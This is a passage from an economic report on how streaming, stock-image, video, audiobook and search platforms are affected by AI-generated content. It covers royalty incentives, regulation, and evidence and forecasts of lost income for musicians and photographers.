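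The model also assumes that the platform earns more when people like more things, and that someone else owns the generator. The first assumption fits an advertising business better than a flat-fee subscription. The second limits the result to case A (outside uploads paid at the normal rate), because a platform that owned the generator would also save on royalties.

A subscription service depends more on what listeners will pay for than on what they like. Wolters Kluwer cites a 2026 study by Friedrichsen and colleagues in which Germans were less willing to pay for AI-generated music than for human-made music, though listeners to electronic music were largely indifferent. A service would therefore take a risk by replacing its singers, but might see no difference if it replaced only its ambient playlists.

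### How far the law reaches

Since 1960, American radio stations have had to tell listeners when someone pays them, in money or anything else of value, to play a song, a practice called payola. The rule doesn't cover streaming services, which are subject only to the general ban on deceiving consumers. So they can accept a royalty discount in return for promotion without announcing it on each track.

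In November 2025 a subscriber tried to close that gap by bringing a proposed class action against Spotify in New York. She argued that Discovery Mode was a modern form of payola because Spotify presented songs as personal recommendations when their owners had accepted a lower rate. Spotify called the claims nonsense and said it disclosed the program. If she wins, Spotify could owe damages, but it could probably keep the program by adding a clearer notice. A payola rule would also not cover case C, since nobody pays a service to promote its own tracks.

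In January 2024, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for EU rules that would make recommendation algorithms transparent, require labels on AI-generated music and stop services from offering visibility in return for lower royalties. The resolution is not binding, and only the European Commission can propose the law.

Competition law is the main threat to a service that owns its music. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for ranking its own shopping service above its rivals', and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Such a case can only be brought against a dominant company, and EU courts usually presume dominance above a 50% market share. *The Canary in the Coal Mine*, a Duke University policy brief, puts Spotify's share of the European streaming market at 56%. The newer Digital Markets Act bars companies that the Commission has named as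 gatekeepers from favoring their own products in rankings, without requiring proof of dominance. The first list of gatekeepers, in 2023, included YouTube but not Spotify.

These rules would make it risky for Google to rank its own generated tracks above a label's. They apply less easily to PFC because Spotify doesn't own that music. A rival label would have to argue that favouring a cheap supplier is itself an abuse.

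The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer generators to mark the output in a form that software can read, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. According to Wolters Kluwer, these duties apply from August 2026, though the Commission proposed in November 2025 to give generators already on the market longer to start marking their output. The duties fall on whoever makes or uses the generator, so a service that only carries other people's files doesn't have to label them. Spotify would have to mark the output of a generator if it offered one. Listeners may still not see a notice, because the marks only have to be readable by software and an invented pianist who resembles no real person may not count as a deepfake.

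In the United States, purely AI-generated works get no copyright. The Copyright Office requires a human author, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2025. Spotify lists the uncertain protection of AI-generated material among its risks, but a service can save money by playing a rain-and-piano track it doesn't own. A rival could copy the track, though this would hardly matter because listeners rarely choose a service for its background tracks. The lack of copyright may even help the service, since there is no copyright owner to pay.

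The Trichordist's *Songwriters Are Being Asked to Accept Something We've Never Seen Before*, from a site that campaigns for artists' rights, asks whether AI tracks should earn the songwriting royalties set by US law, given that they may not qualify for copyright. About a fifth of the royalty pool goes to songs, so uploaders could lose 1.40 of the 7 they collect in case A. If services divided the same total among the remaining songs, human songwriters would get that money back and the services would gain nothing. Uploaders could try to keep the royalties by writing their own lyrics.

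### What the proposed remedies would change

User-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's money among the music that subscriber played, would make bot fraud unprofitable in case A. It would also reduce what a service saves by using cheap music. In the example of the two subscribers who each put €7 into the pool, one plays 900 rain recordings and the other plays 100 songs by a band. If the service owned the rain recordings and counted their plays, it would keep €12.60 under pro-rata payment but only €7 under user-centric payment. It would still have a reason to steer people towards its own music, but less reason to focus on those who play music all night.

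A separate pool for AI tracks would return the lost 7 to other rights holders in case A. It would also remove the saving from generated tracks in case C, as long as the service couldn't count them in the main pool. It wouldn't affect human-made PFC. A related proposal, from the law firm Venable's *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026), is to let anyone upload music without giving every upload the same royalties or the same access to recommendations. Venable warns that fraudsters won't label themselves honestly and that detectors will sometimes wrongly flag real musicians, who would then lose income.

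Duke's brief recommends mandatory AI labels. These would not change any payment in the three cases, and they work only if listeners respond by skipping tracks or cancelling. They would also miss the ghost artists, because people wrote and played their music. Labeling tracks that the service pays less for would address case B, since listeners would know why an editor might have picked them.

Wolters Kluwer discusses a right that would guarantee authors and performers a payment they couldn't sign away. This would be the most useful remedy for a composer who takes a flat fee. Suppose the law required a service to pay composers and performers a tenth of the normal royalty on top of what it pays the supplier in case B. The relative rate would rise from 30% to 40%, and the service's saving would fall from 4.90 to 4.20. But a supplier might respond by cutting its fees, and the right could make AI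 more attractive because a generator has no performer to pay.

Wolters Kluwer suggests a minimum share for human-made music, modelled on the EU rule that at least 30% of a video service's catalogue must be European works. AI tracks get 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, so a similar minimum for streams would have no effect at present. Requiring platforms to display human-made music prominently would do more.

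| Remedy | Case A: outside AI tracks at the normal rate | Case B: human-made music at a discount | Case C: the service's own generated tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-centric payment | Fraud stops paying; the service still keeps 30 | Smaller saving if heavy listeners play the cheap music | Same as case B |
| Separate pool for AI tracks | Other rights holders get the 7 back | No change | No saving |
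| Mandatory AI labels | Uploaders may lose plays | No change | The service may lose subscribers |
| Payment that musicians can't sign away | Little change | Smaller saving | No change |

### Who has leverage?

Star artists have the most protection. Their labels can threaten to leave a platform, and Spotify needs each artist's agreement before fans can remix their songs. Grainge says of consent to use an artist's name, likeness and voice, "That's religion", in Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on AI, Spotify*. Lesser-known artists on a major label benefit from the same contracts, although Universal says TikTok removed their music first.

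"I'm not in the functional music industry," Grainge said, adding that there had always been music to help people sleep. Universal has little financial reason to defend the people who make functional music. Its digital chief, Michael Nash, told investors there was no sign that AI dilution was a material problem for the company. He said the ten biggest AI acts of 2025 had less than 0.015% of the streams of the top 50,000 acts in the United States, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more*. That comparison leaves out thousands of anonymous background tracks, which would be the easiest to replace.

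The labels can also use their power to get a share of the income from AI instead of blocking the technology. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026) reported that Warner's artists and songwriters will share in what Suno earns from its more than 2 million paying subscribers. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, expects AI to shift the basis for royalties from market share to the songs that a generated track draws on. That would favour the owners of "familiar and iconic" music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more*. A composer who releases study music under an invented name would get little from this, because users don't ask generators to imitate invented artists.

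These composers have almost no leverage from withholding their music. If Johan Röhr's label had pulled his 41 tracks from the Stress Relief playlist, Spotify could have replaced them the same day, and few listeners would have noticed. Many composers have also sold their rights outright, so they can't pull their music. Acting together might help, but competition law can treat self-employed musicians who agree on a price as a cartel. Duke's brief recommends that the EU and Britain make clear that these musicians may bargain as a group. That would improve their position against a stock-music company that needs composers, but not against a service that can generate the music itself.

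## Have image, video, book and search platforms followed the same pattern?

Photographers who sell through stock-image sites have about as little leverage as composers of background music, since a customer who needs a picture of a petrol pump rarely cares who took it. Stock images provide the best evidence outside music that AI-generated work replaces human work. But much of the replacement came from outside sellers and other companies' generators, so the marketplaces did not always profit. Video, book and search companies have similar incentives, but there is less evidence that they have acted on them.

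### How stock-image sites pay

A stock-image site licenses ready-made photographs and illustrations to publishers, advertisers and small businesses. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large marketplace where customers pay monthly for a set number of images, and the artist gets 33% of the price of each image a customer uses. On a $30 plan for ten images, the artist earns about $1 per download.

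An image site that pays per download owes money each time a customer downloads a photograph, whereas a music service usually owes a share of its revenue. If the customer uses an image from the site's own generator instead, the site saves that payment, regardless of which downloads are counted. The incentive to replace human work is therefore more direct than in music.

Shutterstock, one of the biggest sites, also pays contributors when it licenses their images to companies that train AI. The company says it puts 20% of this revenue into a Contributor Fund and divides the money according to how much of each contributor's content is in the datasets. So a photograph that has sold a thousand times earns no more from the fund than one that has never sold.

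The stock photographer Robert Kneschke asked 58 others what they had received from Shutterstock's fund in 2023. The median payment was $0.0069 per image, and the median portfolio had 2,112 images, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). At that rate, a portfolio of that size would have earned about $15, the same as 15 downloads at $1 each. The sample is small and covers one payout, but it suggests the fund would not replace much lost income from downloads.

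### A marketplace that admitted AI images

In December 2022, the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, which they don't name, announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labeled them. The site banned these images from editorial content, which includes pictures of real brands, so searches for brands could serve as a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 search terms, 395 of which were mainly for brands such as Starbucks. They then compared how the brand and non-brand groups changed after the announcement, which removes the effect of changes that affected the whole site equally.

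Goldberg gave updated estimates in Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*:

| Outcome where the site allowed AI images | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

A group of search terms that produced 100 sales before would now produce about 182, including 72 sales of images made without AI. At $1 per sale, the artists who made those images would get $72 instead of $100, and sellers of AI images would get about $110.

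The site would owe artists $182 instead of $100, because it pays the same rate for AI images. This is like outsiders uploading AI music at the normal royalty rate. The site gains only if the better selection attracts or keeps enough subscribers. Goldberg and Lam think the selection did attract buyers, but they measured downloads, and extra downloads by existing subscribers cost the site money. If the site had made the AI images itself, it would owe only the $72 for non-AI images.

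Sales of images made without AI and the number of artists making them fell by almost the same percentage, so average sales per remaining artist barely changed. But those artists were producing about a fifth more images each, and so selling a smaller share of them. Some of the 29% of artists who dropped out of the count may have switched to AI rather than left the site, since the count includes only artists still making images without it.

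Some artists became inactive before they faced any competition. The site put its new policy into effect six months after announcing it, and Goldberg and Lam (2025) estimate that about 14% fewer artists were active during those months. This suggests that a platform's announcement alone can reduce the supply of human work.

Goldberg and Lam used a random forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate image quality from what had sold before AI images arrived, so their measure reflects commercial appeal rather than artistic merit. Estimated quality rose slightly for images made without AI, which suggests that the weaker artists left. Goldberg summarizes this as "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave" (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*).

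Buyers probably gained from having more good images to choose from, but it is less certain that the images became more varied. The 2025 paper found that AI images made the selection more varied. In a 2026 summary, Goldberg instead describes AI images as heavily concentrated in a few kinds, which may limit their value, and says that artists working without AI moved into niches.

The comparison could exaggerate the harm if photographers responded to AI by taking more pictures of brands, because that would raise output in the group meant to be unaffected. Goldberg and Lam matched the groups a different way and got largely consistent results. They couldn't see exact sales, so they recorded whether each image had sold at least once, which is a reasonable substitute because most images never sell and few sell repeatedly.

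Photographers had some protection in categories with pictures of people. The site requires a signed release from anyone who appears in an image, which is a problem when a generated face resembles a real person. Many AI images were still added to these categories, but production without AI fell by about 17%, compared with 23% in other categories.

Evidence from other art sites is mixed. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators who didn't adopt AI posted less on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, after a major image generator launched. Their posts also got fewer bookmarks. Posting fell more among artists who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as those from Pokémon. Comic artists were less affected, probably because comics need a consistent style across panels.

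By contrast, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) found that orders and revenue rose on a Chinese site where customers commission artists. Most of the growth came from personal rather than business orders, and established artists gained most. Customers there hire an artist, who can use AI to work faster, whereas stock-image customers choose between finished pictures.

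### Adobe and Shutterstock

Adobe owns a marketplace, Adobe Stock, and a generator, Firefly. It trained Firefly's first commercial version partly on Adobe Stock images, and Adobe Stock contributors can't opt out of training. On 17 September 2026 Adobe paid them its fourth annual Firefly bonus, which it says is discretionary. The amount depends on how many of a contributor's works Adobe considered for training over a year and how many licences those works sold.

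Because Adobe's bonus is linked to sales, it rewards popular photographers more than Shutterstock's fund does, and a photographer who loses sales to Firefly can also expect a smaller bonus. RedShark News reported that forum users mentioned payments of about $400 for 10,000 photographs after the third bonus, or four cents each. At $1 per download, one sale earns as much as the bonus on 25 photographs.

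Adobe also pays a flat fee for pictures that it gives away in a free collection. It pays 10 credits, probably $10, for the right to offer a photograph there permanently, and owes nothing more however many people download it. At $1 per download, Adobe would pay the same amount after ten downloads.

Adobe (2026) told investors in March that its traditional stock business was declining faster than planned, and that it wanted to give customers a "meaningful choice between stock and generative AI". Adobe's chief executive put the stock business at about $450 million, according to MarketBeat. That is less than 2% of Adobe's annualized revenue, so Adobe can afford to let Firefly take stock customers. Adobe hasn't said how many of them moved to Firefly, or whether it makes more profit on a generated image than on a licensed one. Firefly also offers models from Google and OpenAI, which Adobe presumably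 pays for.

Shutterstock's policy is closer to self-preferencing. In guidance from April 2024, it told contributors that they couldn't submit AI-generated images, while images that customers made with its own generator would go into its library for others to license. It argued that nobody could prove ownership of outside AI images or check that the artists behind them had been paid. Those are real problems, and contributors share in the income from Shutterstock's generator through the fund. But the rule also means that the only AI images allowed on Shutterstock's site are those made with its own generator.

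Shutterstock's content business has shrunk even though the company owns a generator. In the third quarter of 2026, content revenue fell 19% from a year earlier to $158.1 million, and paid downloads fell from 111.7 million to 90.9 million, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026). Revenue per download was about $1.74 in both years, so the decline came from fewer downloads rather than lower prices. The filing summary doesn't give a cause.

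Revenue from data, distribution and services fell by 76% to $15.8 million. Even if all of that had come from data licences, a 20% share for contributors would have been only about $3 million, compared with $13 million a year earlier. Photographers who hoped training payments would make up for lost downloads saw both fall.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) collected the best evidence on where customers went while investigating a plan by Getty Images, another large stock-image company, to buy Shutterstock. Rival suppliers estimated that generative AI had already replaced about 10% of stock-image use, according to the CMA's *Final report* (2026). Two large advertising agencies said they had cut their spending with Getty and Shutterstock partly because of AI.

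Those customers mostly used generators from OpenAI, Adobe, Google and Midjourney. In the CMA's survey, only 24% of Shutterstock's customers had tried its AI tools, and none of Getty's customers had tried Getty's tools. The CMA's *Summary of Final Report* (2026) cited competition from AI as one reason the merger wouldn't harm the stock-image market. Getty later dropped the deal for commercial reasons, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026).

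Music subscribers still need a streaming service for the songs they already know, but a business that wants a picture of a handshake can generate one instead of using a stock site.

### Video feeds

YouTube gives creators 55% of the advertising money from long videos. For Shorts, its vertical clips, it pools the advertising money and gives creators 45% of the part allocated to them. That part covers only views of Shorts made by creators who have joined YouTube's payment programme, so YouTube owes creators nothing for views of anyone else's clips.

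Suppose a feed of Shorts without music earns $100 from advertising, and every clip comes from a creator in the programme. YouTube pays the creators $45. If a fifth of the views move to AI-generated clips by other creators in the programme, YouTube still pays $45. If they move to AI-generated clips by people outside the programme, YouTube pays $36 and keeps another $9.

In September 2025, Google began offering its video generator, Veo, free inside YouTube Shorts. It also told CNBC that year that it trained its AI on some YouTube videos. Under these payment rules, Google could profit from generated clips without publishing any under its own name. But it saves just as much on hobbyists' phone videos, and YouTube depends on successful creators, who can take their audiences to TikTok.

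YouTube requires people to disclose realistic AI video, but disclosure doesn't reduce a video's reach or its right to earn money (Cao, 2026, *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*). Cao argues that platforms that reward attention regardless of who or what made the work will drive out people who spent years learning to make it. In Cao's model, platforms stop checking when checking costs more than they gain from telling good work from bad. YouTube's new rule on AI-generated music is a partial counterexample, but it doesn't cover video.

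The video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in late 2025 and classed 104 of the first 500 Shorts it saw as AI-generated. One account is a small test, and Kapwing didn't measure how many of the clips came from Google's generator or whether their makers were in the payment programme. The result shows that YouTube recommends AI video to new users, but not that it does so to save money.

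In September 2025 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI-generated clips. At first it used generators from Midjourney and Black Forest Labs as well as Meta's own work. Meta has less to save on each view than YouTube, because it pays nothing directly for most of the short videos on Instagram. It is more likely to benefit by keeping people watching advertisements without having to wait for popular creators to post.

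ByteDance makes the video generator Seedance and runs Hongguo, a free Chinese app for short dramas. Hongguo shares some of its advertising revenue with the producers. A producer who uses Seedance to avoid hiring actors still collects that share, so the actors lose work and ByteDance may gain a Seedance customer. ByteDance would save the producer's share only if it made the dramas itself.

There seems to be no public evidence, as of December 2026, that YouTube, Meta or ByteDance ranks its own generated videos above work it must pay for. Meta's Vibes, a separate feed for generated clips, comes closest, but adding a feed that people choose to open is different from changing the recommendations they already use.

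### Audiobooks and Kindle Unlimited

Self-published authors who want an audiobook on Audible, which Amazon owns, have usually paid a narrator by the hour or shared their royalties with one. In 2023 Audible began testing Virtual Voice, which turns a self-published ebook into an audiobook using Amazon's synthetic voices. Under the terms at that time, if an author sold only through Audible and split royalties equally with a narrator, each got 20% of the sale. With Virtual Voice the author got 40%.

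| Share of a $10 sale | Author | Narrator | Audible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human narrator, shared royalty | $2 | $2 | $6 |
| Virtual Voice | $4 | – | $6 |

Audible owned the AI narration tool, Virtual Voice, but authors kept the money saved on narration. Audible gained by having more audiobooks to sell. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Audible had more than 40,000 Virtual Voice titles, and in 2025 Audible also offered AI narration to publishers.

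Many of the 40,000 books would probably never have had a narrator, because a ten-hour recording at $250 an hour costs $2,500 and most self-published books sell few copies. So the total doesn't measure how many narrators lost a job. A better measure would track authors who had paid narrators before, or publishers' spending on narration, but Audible doesn't release data on either.

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription, is closer to Spotify. Amazon sets aside a fund each month, recently around $60 million, and divides it by the number of pages subscribers read. Suppose they read 13.3 billion pages, so each page earns $0.0045. If AI-generated books add 10% to the pages read and the fund stays the same, the rate falls to about $0.0041, and other authors together lose about $5.5 million a month.

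Unlike Spotify, which promises a fixed share of revenue, Amazon decides the size of the fund each month. It can let the rate fall, as in the example, or add $6 million to the fund to keep the rate steady. If subscribers read books that Amazon owned, Amazon could also shrink the fund, and authors would have trouble telling why. They can't easily sell elsewhere, because an ebook in Kindle Unlimited must be exclusive to Amazon.

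Since September 2023 Amazon has required authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, and has limited them to publishing three new titles a day. It doesn't show readers the disclosure or publish the share of pages that come from these books. In June 2023 the novelist Caitlyn Lynch looked through a Kindle bestseller list for teenage romance and judged only 19 of its 100 books to be genuine. Amazon removed the nonsense titles. Bots had probably inflated their popularity, as they did for Michael Smith's music, so the ranking is weak evidence of what readers wanted.

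Every AI book that people read through the service therefore dilutes Kindle authors' income, but the size of the effect is unknown. There is also no public evidence that Amazon steers subscribers towards AI books to reduce its payments.

### AI answers in search

Google never paid most publishers for appearing in its search results. It sent them visitors, and publishers made money by showing those visitors advertisements or selling them subscriptions. In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its results in the United States, and it has since extended them to many other countries. When a summary answers a searcher's question, the publisher loses the visit and any revenue it would have brought.

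Google's search summaries are a weaker match for the music case because Google doesn't avoid a royalty when someone reads one. It may still keep more advertising revenue. Google sells the advertisements on many publishers' pages and has said that publishers keep about 68% of the revenue. If a visitor would have seen $10 worth of these advertisements on a publisher's page, Google would have kept about $3.20. It keeps the full $10 if the person sees advertisements of the same value on Google's own page. If another company sells the publisher's advertisements, Google loses no advertising revenue by keeping the reader on its own page.

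The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, the adults clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Records of real browsing are better evidence than a survey, but Google doesn't show summaries at random. People who ask simple questions are more likely to get one, and might have clicked less anyway.

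The Reuters Institute at Oxford University reported in January 2026, using data from the analytics company Chartbeat, that Google searches had sent a third fewer visits to more than 2,500 news sites over the previous year. AI Overviews may not have caused the whole decline, because people were also moving to chatbots and social video for news.

Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. In August 2025 Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that the average click was slightly higher in quality. She said traffic was shifting towards forums, videos and podcasts. Google's total could therefore hold steady while news publishers lost visits. Google hasn't released the data behind Reid's claim of stable clicks, so outsiders can't check it.

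In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' work and YouTube videos for AI. Publishers complain that they can't easily keep their work out of Google's AI summaries without also harming their place in search results, which gives them less choice than a record label has with Spotify.

### The cases compared

| Case | How people were paid | Who owns the generator | Evidence of replacement |
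|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace in Goldberg and Lam | Share of each download | Various companies; outside sellers used it | **Documented:** non-AI sales fell by 28% |
| Adobe Stock | Share of each download | Adobe | **Incentive only:** stock is declining, but the number moving to Firefly is unknown |
| Shutterstock and Getty | Share of each download | Mostly other companies | **Documented:** rivals put it at about 10% of stock-image use |
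| YouTube, Meta and ByteDance video | Share of advertising, or nothing | The platforms and outside companies | **Incentive only** |
| Audible | Hourly fee or shared royalty | Amazon | **Incentive only:** the author may keep the saving |
| Kindle Unlimited | Share of a monthly fund | Mostly other companies | **Incentive only:** size of the dilution unknown |
| Google search | Visits from search results | Google | **Partly documented:** fewer clicks, but the cause of the total loss is disputed |

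## Have musicians lost income to synthetic music?

Nobody has measured a loss among musicians comparable to that of stock photographers, who lost more than a quarter of their sales on a marketplace that allowed AI images. The best-documented case of lost music income is Michael Smith's bot fraud, which took more than $8 million from other rights holders. Total payments to the music industry have kept growing, but musicians who earn a small part of that total could still be losing income, and pay for much commissioned work isn't counted in streaming royalties.

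### Total payments

IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, put worldwide revenue from recorded music at $31.7 billion in 2025. Revenue grew 6.4% that year and 4.7% in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* (2026). The 2025 total is more than double the $14 billion reported for 2014 in WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (2025).

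IFPI counts the money that reaches labels, distributors and artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* (2026). Distributors also deliver AI-generated tracks, so IFPI's total may include some income from synthetic music.

Growth continued into 2026, at least in the United States. The RIAA (2026), the trade association for American record companies, reported industry revenue of $6 billion for the first half of the year, up 6.9%, which outpaced inflation.

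Spotify's payments to the music industry rose from $10 billion in 2024 to more than $11 billion in 2025, according to Music Week's *Spotify paid out $11 billion to the music industry in 2025* (2026). Spotify says its payments grew more than twice as fast as the industry's other income. Part of the rise may come from exchange rates, because the dollar fell against the euro in 2025 and many subscribers pay in currencies other than the dollar.

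### Who gets the money

Independent artists and labels accounted for half of Spotify's royalties in 2025, according to Hellman (2026), in *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists*. This is weak evidence that small acts are doing well. According to The Verge Today's *Spotify 11 billion in royalties* (2026), that half includes musicians who release their own work or are on independent labels, but it may also include library music and ghost artists. Spotify's spokesman, Chris Macowski, said the company had no more detailed breakdown. But Spotify could presumably produce one, since it pays each supplier separately and its editors reportedly had a dashboard showing how much of a playlist came from cheaper suppliers.

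The independent half probably also includes people who upload AI tracks through a distributor. Deezer's streaming figures suggest that they received between $17 million and $50 million of Spotify's payments in 2025, which would be less than 1% of that half. Spotify could have paid musicians that much less and still truthfully reported that independents received about half.

Spotify also reports that the number of artists whose music generated more than $100,000 in royalties rose from 11,600 in 2023 to 12,500 in 2024 and more than 13,800 in 2025 (Media Confidential, *Spotify Touts Gains For Music Artists*, 2026). More than 1,500 artists passed $1 million. But if every artist's royalties rose by 10%, an artist who had generated $91,000 would pass $100,000 without gaining a larger share of streams. Spotify also counts these royalties before labels take their cut.

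Most musicians earn much less than this. Duke University's brief cites a 2023 census in which British musicians earned an average of £20,700 a year from music, and 43% earned less than £14,000. The brief also reports that 0.4% of artists get more than 60% of British streams. The census took place before generated tracks reached streaming services in large numbers, so it is a useful baseline, but the brief found no comparable figures for other years. Low incomes alone are not evidence that AI has displaced musicians, because their incomes were already low.

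### The forecast of a 24% loss

CISAC, the international body for the societies that collect creators' royalties, commissioned the most widely quoted estimate of what musicians might lose. Its *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) estimated that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028 and urged policymakers to protect creators' rights. CISAC's members benefit from stronger copyright rules, so it had an interest in a high estimate.

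The consulting firm that made the estimate described its method in PMP Strategy's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual* (2024). It first projected what collecting societies would receive for music in 2028 if there were no generative AI, which came to about €16 billion. It then estimated how much of each source of income AI music would replace:

| Source of creators' income | Share lost to AI in 2028 |
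|---|---|
| Digital services | 30% |
| Television and radio | 22% |
| Live and background music | 22% |
| CDs and video | 21% |

Together these losses came to €4 billion in 2028, and €10 billion over the five years to 2028.

PMP Strategy based these percentages on workshops with collecting societies and about 50 interviews, mostly with people in the music and audiovisual industries. They are informed guesses, because PMP Strategy did not observe listeners or customers switching to AI music. It also assumed that current conditions would continue, so the estimate presumably leaves out new licence fees from AI companies.

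PMP Strategy expected only about €0.9 billion of the €4 billion loss to come from music streaming. Most would come from uses such as social media videos, television and shops, where a business chooses the music. It forecast that AI-generated music would account for about 60% of music libraries' revenue in 2028, compared with 20% on traditional streaming services.

"Music creators" here means songwriters, as Complete Music Update's *AI generated music will suck €4 billion a year away* pointed out, so any loss to performers would be extra. The 24% is a loss compared with a future without AI, not with today's income. Taking €4 billion from €16 billion leaves €12 billion, close to the €12.59 billion that societies collected for music in 2024, according to CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025). If the forecast came true, songwriters' total income could stop growing for a few years.

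GEMA and SACEM, the German and French collecting societies, commissioned a similar forecast from the research firm Goldmedia. They reported that 27% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, or about €950 million a year in the two countries. The similar result adds little confidence, because Goldmedia also relied on expert interviews and worked for collecting societies.

### The forecast against the results

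PMP Strategy expected AI music to earn about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025. The share on Deezer that November was about 0.5%. Other services may have had higher shares, since Deezer doesn't recommend these tracks, but there is no public evidence that any large service reached 5% in 2025.

Collecting societies' income also grew faster than the forecast implied. Schlinger (2026) reported in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* that their total for all art forms rose 11.3% to €15.5 billion in 2025, according to CISAC's newest figures. But about 52% of the increase came from The MLC, the American collector of mechanical royalties, which CISAC counted for the first time. Without The MLC, the total grew by about 5.4%.

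Digital music income rose 27.9% to €6.57 billion. Even if all of The MLC's money is digital income, the other societies' digital income grew by about 12%. PMP Strategy's figures imply that songwriters' income from music streaming would grow by about 4.5% a year between 2023 and 2025 with AI, and about 9% without it. The comparison is rough because digital income includes more than music streaming, but 12% is much closer to the growth rate without AI.

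Television and radio income fell by about 3%, to €3.31 billion. PMP Strategy predicted a fall, but broadcasters' loss of audiences and advertising to online services may also have contributed. Income from live and background music rose 7.7%, but that category combines concerts with music played in shops, so growth in concert income could hide a fall in what shops pay.

The results in France and Germany are less reassuring. Sacem's *2025 Results* (2026) describes the domestic market as generally stable, at €859 million. Sacem distributed 9% more in 2025, but the growth came from abroad, where its collections rose 13%. In Germany, GEMA's payments rose only 1.4%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Germany's GEMA paid out $1.3B to rightsholders in 2025, up 1.4% YoY*. Income could be flat because synthetic music offset growth that would otherwise have occurred, but mature markets can also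 stagnate without AI.

PMP Strategy's forecast cannot be judged for another two years. It placed €4 billion of the €10 billion loss in 2028 alone, and AI music's share of Deezer's streams at least doubled in the five months to April 2026. The forecast was too high for 2025 but could still prove roughly right for 2028.

### Commissions, library music and session work

Musicians' first losses should appear in production music, the ready-made or commissioned music used in advertisements, television, games and corporate videos. The consulting firm Bain expects AI to provide a cheap, royalty-free alternative to this music and to sleep and study music. A business that generates a track saves the whole licence or commissioning fee.

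The available income figures are too broad to show whether musicians have lost income to synthetic music. RIAA reported that American record companies earned more in the first half of 2026 from sync licences, which allow recordings to be used in films, advertisements and games. However, advertisers often buy these licences to get a song that people recognise, and a company that sells anonymous library tracks may not appear in RIAA's figures. Growth in sync income therefore doesn't rule out losses for library composers.

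GEMA reported a fall in its income from the advertising market in 2025 but didn't attribute it to AI. Advertisers may have spent less. GEMA said its income from live and background music rose from €502 million to €530 million.

Record companies' worldwide income from performance rights, which includes payments from broadcasters and public places that play recordings, grew by only 0.3% in 2025, to $2.9 billion, according to Music Week's *IFPI* (2026). Shops switching to generated music would reduce this income, but weak radio revenue could also explain the slow growth.

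Surveys provide more direct evidence that people are using AI in place of paid music. Berklee College of Music and Adobe surveyed 1,003 people, including video creators, musicians, brand marketers and music supervisors. Of these, 32.7% had used AI-generated music as the final audio track in something they published (*BEATL x Adobe Present In Sync*, 2026).

That figure counts people who used a generated track once the same as people who use nothing else. It also doesn't show what they would otherwise have used, which might have been a free track or their own music. Berklee (2026) found that social platforms had overtaken traditional music libraries as the main source of music for video. Libraries could therefore be losing customers to the song catalogues built into apps like TikTok as well as to generators.

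The best figure on session work comes from Moises, which makes AI music tools, and Water & Music, a music research company. They surveyed 1,021 people who use AI in music, and 19.7% said it had cut their costs for studio time or session musicians. The survey doesn't separate the studios' losses from the musicians' or show how much money was involved.

In the same survey, 26% of musicians who earn money from music said AI had raised their income, 56% had seen no change, and fewer than 4% said it had lowered their income. Session players could still have lost income, because a survey of AI users is more likely to reach the producers who hire them than the players themselves. If a producer pays a guitarist $200 for one part and then generates the next, the producer keeps the $200 the guitarist would have earned.

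Software was replacing session players before generative AI. *The Musicians Union map* from Queen Mary University of London, which collects perceived effects without measuring them, lists orchestral software such as Spitfire Audio's among the reasons for hiring fewer musicians. Spitfire sells samples of real players, so a fall in orchestral bookings would not by itself show that generative AI was the cause.

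Most of the percentages cited in this debate measure musicians' expectations, not lost income. Of 14,795 GEMA and SACEM members surveyed in late 2023, 71% feared that AI could stop music creators from making a living. A joint report by British creators' organisations, covered by The Independent, found that nearly three-quarters of musicians feared for their careers. Working musicians may foresee a loss of income before it appears in financial data.

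### How a rising total can hide a loss

Suppose a service pays €100 in royalties in one year, including €5 to people who make functional music. Total payments then rise by 10%. Functional music keeps its 5% share of streams, but AI-generated tracks take 60% of those streams and earn the normal rate.

| Payments to | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other musicians | €95 | €104.50 | +10% |
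| People who make functional music | €5 | €2.20 | −56% |
| Uploaders of AI-generated functional music | – | €3.30 | – |
| Total | €100 | €110 | +10% |

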